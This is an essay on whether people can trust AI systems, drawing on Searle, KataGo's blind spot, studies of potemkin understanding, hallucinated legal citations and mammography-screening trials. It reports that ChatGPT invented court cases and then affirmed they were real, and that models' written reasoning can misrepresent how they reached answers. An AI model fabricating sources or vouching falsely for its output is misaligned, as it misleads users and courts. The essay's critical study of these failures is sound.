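John Searle thought that no amount of good performance could establish understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself in a closed room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he can't read. He uses the rules to match the characters by shape and passes out other characters. The rules are so good that his answers could have come from a native speaker, yet he understands none of them. A computer running a program does no more than he does, since it too handles symbols by their form. Searle concluded that running a program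 is not enough for understanding.

In 1999 he adapted the story to chess. A man who has never heard of the game receives symbols that stand for positions and looks up which symbols to give back. People outside see excellent chess, but the man inside doesn't know that he is playing a game.

The best-known answer to Searle, the systems reply, is that the whole system of man, rules and notes may understand Chinese even though the man doesn't, because he is only one part of it, as a nerve cell is one part of a brain. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply say the system might still understand it, because the memorised rules could support a second set of abilities in the same head that the man couldn't report on, just as he can't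 report on how he recognises faces.

This exchange has gone on for over forty years, and KataGo's weakness does not settle it. Searle's argument applies equally to a program that never loses, so fixing the ring problem would not bring KataGo closer to understanding in his sense. For the same reason, a person choosing a Go program can ignore his argument, just as a person who wanted help with chess moves could get excellent advice from the man in the chess room.

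Other tasks require acting on what the symbols are about, and for these tasks an adviser who doesn't understand the symbols is of limited use. If a message in Chinese warned of a fire in the building, the man in Searle's Chinese room might send out a sensible reply and stay in his chair.

### Smith on reckoning and judgement

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, built his account around that limitation. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he describes what present machines do as "reckoning", which is calculation over representations, however sophisticated. A person with judgement also knows that her representations are about a world that may differ from them, and she takes responsibility for getting that world right. She cares whether she is mistaken, and would give up a neat conclusion if it did not fit the facts. Smith thinks reckoning can be very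 useful, but he warns against using it for tasks that need judgement.

The pneumonia records, in which zeros apparently stood for normal heart rates, illustrate the difference, although the example isn't his. A program can fit its curve to those zeros and predict well, but a doctor who thinks about the patients knows that the record must be wrong, because a living person does not have a pulse of zero.

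Go has no such gap, because the position in the computer's memory is the position in the game. The game requires only reckoning, so KataGo's failure with rings is a failure of reckoning. This complicates any plan to divide work between machines and people by asking only which tasks need judgement, because a machine can also fail at reckoning, the kind of work that was supposed to suit it.

Smith's idea of judgement combines several things that might exist separately. A program could learn to flag a pulse of zero as an error without caring about the patient or taking responsibility for anything. Someone deciding whether to rely on its warning can test how often it catches such errors. Care and responsibility are more relevant to whether that person could trust the program in the full sense.

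### Whether grasp requires consciousness

Searle tied understanding to consciousness. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) explains that he thought a system has to be conscious before its states can really be about anything. Experts remain deeply divided over whether AI systems could be conscious, so if understanding a task required consciousness, nobody could say with confidence whether any program had understood anything.

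Shevlin points out that researchers already describe some psychological processes without assuming consciousness. They routinely speak of unconscious perception, language processing and attitudes, and explain the behaviour of insects in psychological terms without assuming that insects feel anything. Some people with damage to the visual part of the brain have what is usually called blindsight. They say they see nothing in part of their field of view, yet point to objects there far more accurately than chance. This shows some grasp of where things are without the experience of seeing them, though such patients seldom use the information unless someone urges them to guess. Conscious awareness may therefore help people use information, even if they can pick it up without awareness.

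People can also feel that they understand something when they don't. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and locks, then asked them to write out how the devices work. After trying, people rated their understanding lower, so their initial feeling of understanding had been a poor guide to what they could explain.

Someone who delegates a task to a program needs it to have the kind of grasp that shows in performance. Suppose two Go programs play the same move in every possible position, but one has an inner experience of understanding the game and the other has none. A player preparing for a tournament would get the same help from either. The argument that using a machine learner is an act of trust is about depending on the program's grasp in this sense, so it doesn't depend on whether the program is conscious. Consciousness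 might still matter to the objection, if good will towards another person has to be felt.

In practice, nobody can compare two programs in every position. A delegator sees only a sample, so comprehension matters to her as evidence of how a player will handle the other positions. A player who can say why a ring is in danger will probably recognise the next endangered ring, even if its shape is different, and can also take advice. Tseng and colleagues remark that people can easily tell a novice how to defend against the ring attack, whereas KataGo needed a great many practice games and remained vulnerable to variants.

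### Blind spots in human experts

Experts also miss things that look obvious once someone points them out. In 2008, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave strong chess players a position with a familiar winning sequence and a shorter, less familiar one. Many found only the familiar one. They said they were looking for a better solution, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the one they had. In a 2013 experiment, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small growths. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla about 48 times the size of a typical growth, and 20 of the radiologists did not report it.

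A whole profession can share such a blind spot. Go teachers long warned against invading a corner early at the point three lines from each edge. Programs began to play this early invasion regularly, and professionals soon followed.

So KataGo's blind spot doesn't show that it has no grasp of Go, just as the radiologists' blind spot doesn't show that they had no grasp of lung scans. But a professional who lost a large ring of stones would review the game and be hard to catch the same way again. A fixed copy of KataGo will keep making the same kind of mistake, as will every other copy. An attacker can also practise against a copy in private for as long as it takes, which no human opponent would tolerate.

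Human abilities also tend to come in predictable combinations. Anyone who beats professionals has played thousands of games in which a miscount would have lost her a group, so her opponents can assume that she counts liberties correctly. KataGo reached a higher level without reliably acquiring this beginner's skill, and nobody could tell from its wins what was missing. A student can still sensibly use it to review her own games, where large rings of stones hardly ever occur, but she would be unwise to rely on it when the stakes are high and her opponent has had a long time to study it.

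## Language models that pass professional exams

Professional exams rely on abilities occurring together in predictable combinations, as a Go player does when she assumes her opponent can count liberties. A bar exam samples a small part of a lawyer's work. It doesn't test whether a candidate will look up a case before citing it, or notice that a client has left something out of his story. Clients can still infer a good deal from a pass, because people who can answer the exam's questions have nearly always picked up many other abilities while learning to do so. In 2023, OpenAI reported that its language model GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam. A law firm that gave GPT-4 a junior lawyer's work because of that result would be making the same inference about a program that had learned in a very different way.

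### Why a few questions can reveal so much about a person

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) treats a concept as a rule that sorts examples into valid and invalid ones. A haiku, for instance, has lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who believes the middle line has eight will misjudge every haiku in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake. People misunderstand most concepts in only a few ways, and examiners write questions that detect those misunderstandings.

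Let *f*\* be the correct way of sorting examples, and let *F*ₕ be the set of all the ways in which people sort them, right or wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call the smallest set of questions *S* that meets the following condition a keystone:

if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who answers every question in *S* correctly must therefore have the concept. But a language model may sort examples in a way that no person does. If that way gives the right answer to every question in *S* and wrong answers elsewhere, the model can pass the exam without having the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

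A model's exam score is still a good guide to how it will do on similar exam questions, but the problems clients bring to lawyers are different. Real exams don't meet the formal condition perfectly for people either. Some students pass by cramming, and new doctors work under supervision for years after their exams. But examiners have had only a few years to learn how language models go wrong, compared with generations for students.

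### Correct definitions and wrong uses

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models for potemkin understanding by asking them to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models then had to use the same concepts by judging whether an example fitted, writing examples that met certain constraints, and editing examples so that they did or did not fit. Economics doctoral students wrote the game theory examples, and behavioural scientists labelled Reddit posts for signs of psychological biases.

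The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40 per cent of the writing tasks and 40 per cent of the editing tasks. They were wrong about 27 per cent of the time when judging examples, a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1. GPT-4o, for example, explained correctly that an ABAB poem rhymes alternate lines, then completed such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked about the result, it said the words didn't rhyme.

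Students, too, can often recite a definition that they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues claim that people would do better than the models, but they support this with examples of the models' mistakes, not with scores from people who took the same tests. They did check whether giving a definition was too easy a test, by also requiring a model to judge several examples correctly before they credited it with the concept. Under this stricter requirement, performance on further questions was only modestly better.

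The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these rates no longer describe the best systems, which are much stronger. Models that reason at length before answering had mixed results. OpenAI's o3-mini almost never contradicted itself when it judged examples it had written. But when it graded its own answers to new questions about concepts from an exam, its grades were wrong or inconsistent with those answers about a third of the time.

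A later study of 24 models also found uneven abilities. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs*, the newest models were more than 90 per cent reliable at telling true statements from false ones. They had much more difficulty when a user introduced a false statement with "I believe that", whereas a teacher who knows the right answer can usually recognise that a pupil believes the wrong one.

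### How people judge a model from a few answers

Most users never consult an exam score, but try a model on a few things and judge from its answers what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such judgements. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks on subjects from law to arithmetic.

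For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people saw no connection and kept their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to change it. They then used the judgements to fit a program that predicts how people would react to other pairs. On average, it predicted a 0.46 probability that people would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. In some cases, a wrong answer to an easy question lowered people's expectations for a hard one, while a right answer made little difference. This is a sensible way to judge a person, because people normally learn easy things first.

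Vafa and colleagues show how this habit can make a more capable model give worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user soon learns the first model's limits and gives it only arithmetic. She sees the second model do multivariable calculus and assumes it can also do single-variable calculus, as would be true of a student. If she then gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it will get a third of them wrong.

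To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared people's predicted expectations with the performance of eight of them. The score for one question was

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is the probability of success that people expect, and α sets how heavily the model's mistakes count. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1. GPT-4 came first, with 0.569, when α = 1, which suits someone who uses a model whenever she thinks it more likely to be right than wrong. It came last, with 0.379, when α = 99, which suits someone who wants to be 99 per cent sure that the model is right.

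GPT-4's last place is weak evidence that stronger models mislead people more, because the top score at that setting was only 0.392. More importantly, all eight models scored just under 0.4. With α = 99, nearly all the weight falls on questions that the model gets wrong, so these scores mean that people gave the models about a 60 per cent chance of getting those questions right. On this evidence, people were poor at foreseeing the failures of both weak and strong models, though they had seen only one earlier answer and all eight models are now old.

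### Confidence and fluent explanations

Real users also read explanations, which might help them spot a doubtful answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States questions with explanations of a language model's answers and asked how likely each answer was to be correct (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*). Some groups saw multiple-choice questions so specialised that most people can do little better than guess, while others saw trivia questions. GPT-3.5 answered 55 per cent of the selected questions correctly, Google's PaLM 2 answered 50 per cent, and a version of GPT-4o answered 63 per cent.

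Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability that the model assigns to its answer, which users don't normally see. On multiple-choice questions, this probability is a reasonable guide to whether the answer is right. In the paper's example, the model assigns its answer a probability of 0.46, while a person who reads the explanation puts it at 0.95.

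In a second experiment, the explanations opened with words that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When the words matched the model's internal probability, participants made more accurate estimates and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers chose questions to cover all levels of model confidence fairly evenly, so doubtful answers were more common than in ordinary use. Even someone who expected the models' usual accuracy would have overestimated them on this set. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why longer explanations raised people's confidence, or why more honest wording helped.

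### Invented cases in court filings

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over a personal injury. His lawyers had limited access to federal cases through their research subscription, so they used ChatGPT to find precedents. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions, records that their brief included invented quotations and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

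On 22 June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge falsely named on an invented opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith and penalised them partly for defending the citations instead of correcting them.

A lawyer who has passed the bar exam may misremember a case, but she will rarely invent one with a court, a date and quotations unless she means to deceive. Readers therefore took a detailed citation as a sign that someone had looked up the case. ChatGPT could invent the same details, so they were no longer evidence of research.

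Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who teaches in Paris, had identified 2,334 cases of hallucinations in legal filings by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools, and he doesn't consider the total large.

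His database includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. No one can calculate an error rate from it, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings courts receive or how many false citations pass unnoticed. The fall could also mean that lawyers check more carefully. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

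UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research programs that search a library of real documents before answering still produced false or unsupported material at rates of 17 to 33 per cent. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes an analysis by the company LawDistrict in which invented citations made up only 53 per cent of 3,609 errors. Another 26 per cent misdescribed real cases, and 20 per cent were false quotations.

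Hicks also describes recent tests by Harvey, a company that sells AI to lawyers. Even the strongest models sometimes wrote briefs that made needless concessions, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that other courts had set aside. A clerk can catch an invented case by looking it up, but only someone who knows the client's position will notice a needless concession. The newest models can therefore produce polished legal writing but still lack some of the wider abilities that such writing suggests in a person.

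### Testimony or an instrument reading

When one person tells another something, she usually does more than provide evidence. The philosopher Richard Moran argues that she offers her assurance and takes responsibility for its truth. A thermometer offers no assurance, so to rely on its reading, a user needs to know that someone has tested it, over what range, and with what margin of error.

A language model's answer looks like testimony, but Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that some scholars deny that AI systems have justified beliefs or intend to communicate in the way that people do. If those scholars are right, a chatbot does not vouch for its answers, even when it sounds confident. Developers usually don't vouch for them either, since they warn users not to accept answers uncritically.

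A chatbot's answer is also a poor instrument reading. A thermometer measures one quantity, and its maker can state its likely error. A chatbot's reply to a legal question has no stated error, and the same model may be reliable on contracts and unreliable on immigration. The internal probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues used are closer to a reading because researchers can check them against outcomes. Ordinary users see only the prose, so they do better to treat it as the output of an instrument that they or someone else must test. Its confident tone shouldn't count as evidence unless tests show that the tone varies with accuracy.

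If a junior lawyer had brought her firm the *Varghese* case, a partner could have asked whether she had read it, and she would have known. One of the lawyers in *Mata* did ask ChatGPT whether the case was real, according to screenshots he gave the court, and ChatGPT said it was. That reply came from the same process as the citation, so it was almost no evidence that the case existed. An assistant that can search a collection of real cases may now give a more useful reply, but the lawyer can also check that collection herself.

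The junior lawyer would also have had something at stake. She might have been embarrassed to admit that she hadn't read the case, and she could have lost the right to practise if she lied. Court orders collected by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, show how much a lawyer's punishment can depend on candour after a mistake. In 2023, a Colorado disciplinary judge suspended a lawyer who had discovered false citations before a hearing, didn't tell the court, and then blamed an intern. In 2026, a federal appeals court ordered another lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient had she been more forthcoming.

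Penalties alone would give the partner a reason to rely on the junior lawyer, much as Baier's customers relied on other shoppers' fear of the guards. But the lawyer has also accepted duties to the court and the client, which is the sort of commitment Hawley says trust requires. Neither duties nor penalties guarantee accuracy, and the licensed lawyers in Charlotin's database were subject to both. But these duties and penalties make a lawyer who signs a brief written by a language model responsible for its claims, so a court can question her, and she can correct the record and answer for the mistake.

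### Competence by domain and knowledge of limits

Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, ask what AI systems should be able to do before people use them as sources of knowledge, setting aside whether the systems have intentions. They propose that developers and the public agree on competence thresholds for each domain before wide deployment. Experts would supervise the tests, which would include complex tasks and deliberate attempts to make the system fail. A system would also have to distinguish established facts from inferences, opinions and speculation, and update its knowledge as it encountered new information.

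The proposal also requires a system to be honest about the limits of its knowledge. The philosopher John Hardwig similarly argued that people can trust human experts only if those experts recognise where their expertise ends. Marchal and colleagues want developers to reward models for describing their uncertainty accurately, as well as for giving right answers. A system should also set out, on request, the evidence for a conclusion, how it weighed conflicting sources, and what would show the conclusion to be wrong.

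Testing by domain would stop a developer from using a medical score to advertise legal advice. It wouldn't by itself solve the problem that Mancoridis and colleagues identified, because a model can also pass a legal exam and still misapply legal concepts. The tests would have to include work that lawyers actually delegate, such as writing a brief for a client. A statement of limits would help most where users now guess badly, as they did about the failures of all eight models in the study by Vafa and colleagues.

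The demand for reasons is harder to meet because, as Marchal and colleagues acknowledge, the reasoning that models write out today can misrepresent how they reached their answers. A lawyer can check a cited case without knowing how the model found it, but reading the case won't show her how much weight the model gave it.

Marchal and colleagues also point out that peer review, professional incentives and penalties for dishonesty support the credibility of human experts. For AI, they suggest secure credentials that identify a system's developer and version, public records of corrections, and ways to seek redress. An injured client could use these measures to find out which company to pursue, but the program would still have nothing to lose.

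Some argue that a system which reliably behaves honestly and admits its limits does the same job as an honest person, whatever happens inside it. This is largely right if the question is whether to rely on the system. A lawyer whose AI assistant dependably flags doubtful citations can spend her time on those and check a sample of the rest. But the assistant's past accuracy isn't a commitment, and if it misses an invented case, she will have to explain the citation to the judge.

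## Breast-cancer screening and the evidence of trials

A lawyer who wants to know how often her AI assistant misses an invented case has to check a sample and count. Breast-cancer screening programmes have much stronger evidence. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to screening with or without an AI program, then recorded the cancers that turned up later. People can use these results without knowing how the program reads an image, so screening is a good case for asking how much measured reliability can justify.

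### The MASAI trial

Screening programmes X-ray the breasts of women who have no symptoms. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each set of images, so that one may catch what the other misses. Several countries struggle to do this because they lack experienced breast radiologists, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. Software that took over part of the reading would therefore be useful even if it were no better than a radiologist.

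The Swedish trial, MASAI, enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Its final results appear in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). In one group, two radiologists read each woman's images without AI. In the other, a program called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read the images if the score was low or intermediate, and two read them if it was high (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, but it could not recall anyone for further tests by itself.

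This arrangement cut the reading work by 44 per cent and found 29 per cent more cancers, according to an expert panel's paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The recall and false-positive figures below come from an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
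| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled for tests (first 80,033) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives (first 80,033) | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that appears after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Gommers and colleagues also counted cancers diagnosed within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Interval cancers are the best available sign of what the readers missed, although some were too small to see at the time or had not yet formed. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported screening no worse if they could rule out an interval-cancer rate more than 20 per cent higher. The rate was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per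 cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The trial therefore met its target but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. In remarks quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the researchers acknowledge that it was too small to do so.

The clearest improvement was in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches:

sensitivity = found at screening / (found at screening + interval cancers)

With AI, this is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80 per cent. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the readers correctly clear, did not change.

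The rise in sensitivity may overstate the benefit of screening with AI. Because women were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers. Yet doctors diagnosed about 8.0 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.8 in the other. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only 0.2. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore have stayed hidden until after the trial's follow-up or never caused trouble. The expert panel thinks they were mostly worth finding, since most were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. However, finding a slow cancer that would never have harmed a woman also raises sensitivity, and she may have unnecessary surgery.

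Even so, MASAI provides the kind of evidence that the researchers behind the pneumonia model lacked. A screening programme has to decide whether to replace some of its human reading with the AI program, and MASAI tested that decision against current practice.

### Screening in everyday use

Hospitals do not always use software as a trial prescribes. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites in Germany. The 119 radiologists involved could decide for each examination whether to use a different program, Vara MG. Two radiologists read every set of images, and an examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of them used the program.

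Vara tagged more than half of all examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net" for images that it scored as highly suspicious. The radiologist first read these images without help. If she judged them unsuspicious, the program showed her an alert and the area that had triggered it, and she could change her reading or keep it. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to the diagnosis of 204 cancers. They also found 20 cancers in images that Vara had tagged as normal.

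After statistical correction, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.7 in the other group, and the AI group had slightly fewer recalls. The correction was needed because radiologists had used the program in an unplanned way. Some used Vara's viewer for the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the viewer at first could not enlarge all four images at once. The researchers therefore gave most weight to sets of radiologists who had often used both the viewer and the old software, and took the program's tag into account.

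The correction made a considerable difference to the recall rates. Before correction, the AI group had 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women, against 6.0 in the comparison group, and 44.5 recalls per 1,000, against 38.4. After correction, the recall rates were 37.4 and 38.3. Eisemann and colleagues got similar results with several other methods of correction, but the results still depend on their account of how radiologists chose which women's images to read with AI, a choice the radiologists in MASAI did not make. The German study's advantage is its variety, since it covered machines from five manufacturers and did not exclude radiologists for lack of experience.

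### Radiologists who accept wrong suggestions

Both studies kept radiologists in charge, but this guards against the program's mistakes only if the radiologists notice them. Automation bias is people's tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how strongly it affects radiologists.

The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Beside each image was a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

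| Radiologists' experience | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to Inside Precision Medicine, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the supposed AI system's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow the supposed system when it rated an image as more suspicious than it was.

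A wrong rating does not always mean a missed cancer, because two neighbouring points on the scale can lead to the same decision. The experiment was also small, and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers. But it shows that weak evidence can be enough to give people confidence in a machine. The radiologists had seen ten correct suggestions, and a program that is wrong a quarter of the time would get ten in a row right about once in 18 attempts.

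Experience helped, presumably because a radiologist with a firm view of the image can weigh the suggestion against it. The timing of the suggestion may matter too. Dratsch's radiologists saw it as they rated the image, whereas the German radiologists had already judged the images unsuspicious when an alert appeared, and they rejected more than half of the alerts. Nobody yet knows how many of those rejections were mistakes. According to RSNA, a society of radiologists, Dratsch has also suggested, as remedies, showing users how probable each output is, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions.

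Accepting the program's results too readily also undermines the usual reason for having two readers. Suppose a radiologist and the program each miss one cancer in five. If their misses are unrelated, they will both miss only one cancer in 25. If the radiologist clears everything that the program clears, together they will miss at least one in five. The German radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds on untagged ones. That may be a sensible use of time, since very few of the tagged examinations contained a cancer, but it means that they looked least carefully at the examinations the program rated most likely to be normal.

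None of this discredits MASAI's results. The trial measured how well radiologists and the program performed together, so its results already reflect the harm from any bad suggestions the radiologists accepted. But if a later update made the program worse, the radiologists' decisions might get worse too.

### Accuracy and explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argues that a record of this kind should count for more than an explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019), he considers the demand that a medical program fully justify its recommendations by showing how they follow from the causes at work in the body and the principles of good treatment. London replies that medical knowledge of causes is often incomplete, so doctors already make many decisions they can't explain in this way. In such cases, confirming that a method gives accurate results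 can matter more than explaining how it gets them. He writes that a system's accuracy "relative to viable alternatives must be a central concern" for anyone who wants to earn people's trust.

Sensitivity should be judged against the available alternatives. The 80 per cent achieved with AI may seem low by itself, but it was higher than the 74 per cent achieved by two radiologists without AI. The alternatives also vary by country. A country with too few radiologists may have to choose between one reader with AI and one reader without it, and MASAI did not compare those two.

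Explanations could still be useful alongside a good record. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate account of what a program did can make doctors and the program more accurate as a team and help doctors justify their decisions. The marks on the mammograms in both studies give some of this benefit. A mark shows a radiologist where to look, so she can judge the spot for herself, although it doesn't show how the network reached its score. London need not object to such aids, provided that someone tests whether they improve results, since an explanation would do harm if it made radiologists more confident in wrong suggestions.

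### Computational reliabilism

London's view leaves open what, besides accuracy, makes it reasonable to believe a program's output. The philosopher Juan Durán calls his answer computational reliabilism. It borrows from reliabilism in the theory of knowledge, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. According to *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025), a person is justified in believing a program's output if and only if it comes from a reliable program, meaning one whose outputs are true most of the time. She does not have to follow the program's internal steps.

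Being right most of the time is too weak a standard for screening. Fewer than ten women in 1,000 have a cancer to find, so a program that called every mammogram normal would be right more than 99 per cent of the time without finding a single cancer. A workable standard has to measure missed cancers and false alarms separately, as sensitivity and specificity do.

Durán does not equate reliability with a good record. It is a tendency to give true outputs over a suitable range of cases, and people judge it by what he calls reliability indicators, which fall into three groups:

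- **Technical performance:** low error rates, tests against real outcomes, sound handling of data, and methods that have worked in earlier programs.
- **Scientific practice:** the knowledge of experts in the field, and a fit between what the program does and established theories and concepts.
- **Social scrutiny:** debate among researchers, repetition of results, and further testing by people who did not build the program.

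He insists on the last two because accuracy alone can mislead. In 2016, two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs and reported that it could separate criminals from other people with about 95 per cent accuracy. When they shuffled the labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggested it had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán objects that "criminal" is a social and legal category, and that the program used nothing that researchers know about crime. Its accuracy gave nobody a good reason to judge a stranger a criminal by his face.

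London could reply that the test was at fault because it showed only that the program could sort those photographs, and that a better test of accuracy would have been enough. Mammography seems to favour him, because a biopsy can show whether a suspicious spot is cancer. But a biopsy cannot settle whether finding another case counts as a success. Screening with AI found more cancers in both programs, and in the German study much of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. After correction, readers found 1.4 such cases per 1,000 women with AI and 0.8 without. Some of these, but not all, would have become invasive. Judging whether it was good to find them depends on what doctors know about the disease and on how they weigh early treatment against unnecessary treatment. Durán's second and third groups of indicators cover that judgement,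 and a higher detection rate cannot replace it.

### Whether past reliability carries over

The usual objection to relying on a program's track record is that the next hospital may differ from the last one. Durán accepts that a program may be reliable only locally, and gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, although reporters found that IBM had exaggerated its abilities. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. This disagreement shows that success in one country's hospitals is a poor guide to how a program will fit into another's, though it doesn't prove that the program was wrong.

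Even if a program reads images equally well everywhere, its results can change with the population. Let *p* be the proportion of women who have cancer, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. Then

share of recalled women who have cancer = s × p / [s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)]

At the sensitivity and specificity MASAI reported for AI-supported reading, if eight in 1,000 women screened had cancer, about 30 per cent of those recalled would have it. In a younger population with two cancers per 1,000, the same program would produce a figure of about 10 per cent, so nine in ten recalled women would go through worry and tests without having cancer. Sensitivity and specificity may also change, for example if a new hospital's X-ray machines differ from those that produced the original images.

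Vara's makers released ten software updates during the German study, three of which changed the underlying AI models. The study's results therefore average over several versions, and a woman screened today may be screened with a later one.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, apply computational reliabilism to doctors and programs working together. They start from complementarity, which exists when the team makes smaller errors than either member would alone:

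error of team < smaller of (error of person, error of AI)

Researchers can check complementarity only afterwards, when they know the right answers, so it can't help a radiologist decide whether to accept the suggestion in front of her. A team can also meet the standard when both members are poor, or do better on average but worse for some group of patients. Ferrario and colleagues therefore treat past success as one indicator of reliability among several, and ask researchers to report whether it continues after updates and how much effort the checking takes. MASAI could not test complementarity because the program did not read the images alone in any group. It showed that the program with fewer human readings did at least as well as two radiologists, which is what people running a screening programme most need to know.

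Two studies with similar results, from different countries and with different software, make it more likely that the general approach will work elsewhere, but they do not show that any other program is reliable. A hospital can test a new program on its own old images, where it already knows who had cancer, but it will struggle to notice a later decline. Suppose it screens 10,000 women a year, 80 of whom have cancer. If sensitivity fell from 80 to 70 per cent, the hospital would find 56 cancers instead of 64. Chance could easily cause a difference of eight, and the missed cancers might take two years to appear. To catch such a fault early, the hospital needs others to pool results from many sites and share the findings.

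### Hatherley on patients and doctors

The philosopher Joshua Hatherley argues in *Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) that no record of this kind could make a program trustworthy. He compares a burglar, who relies on a homeowner to leave for work at nine, with a man whose doctor has looked after him through 15 years of chronic illness. The burglar may have excellent evidence that the homeowner will leave, but he does not trust the homeowner. Hatherley concludes, as Ryan does, that AI can be reliable but not trustworthy, because it has no motives and nobody can properly blame it.

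He then argues that if programs become better than doctors at diagnosis and at choosing treatments, doctors will have a duty to defer to them. Patients will then depend on the program's judgement instead of the doctor's, and since they cannot trust a program, their relationship with the doctor will involve less trust. That would be a loss in itself, and it could also harm their health, because patients who trust their doctors are more willing to seek care, reveal sensitive information and follow treatment.

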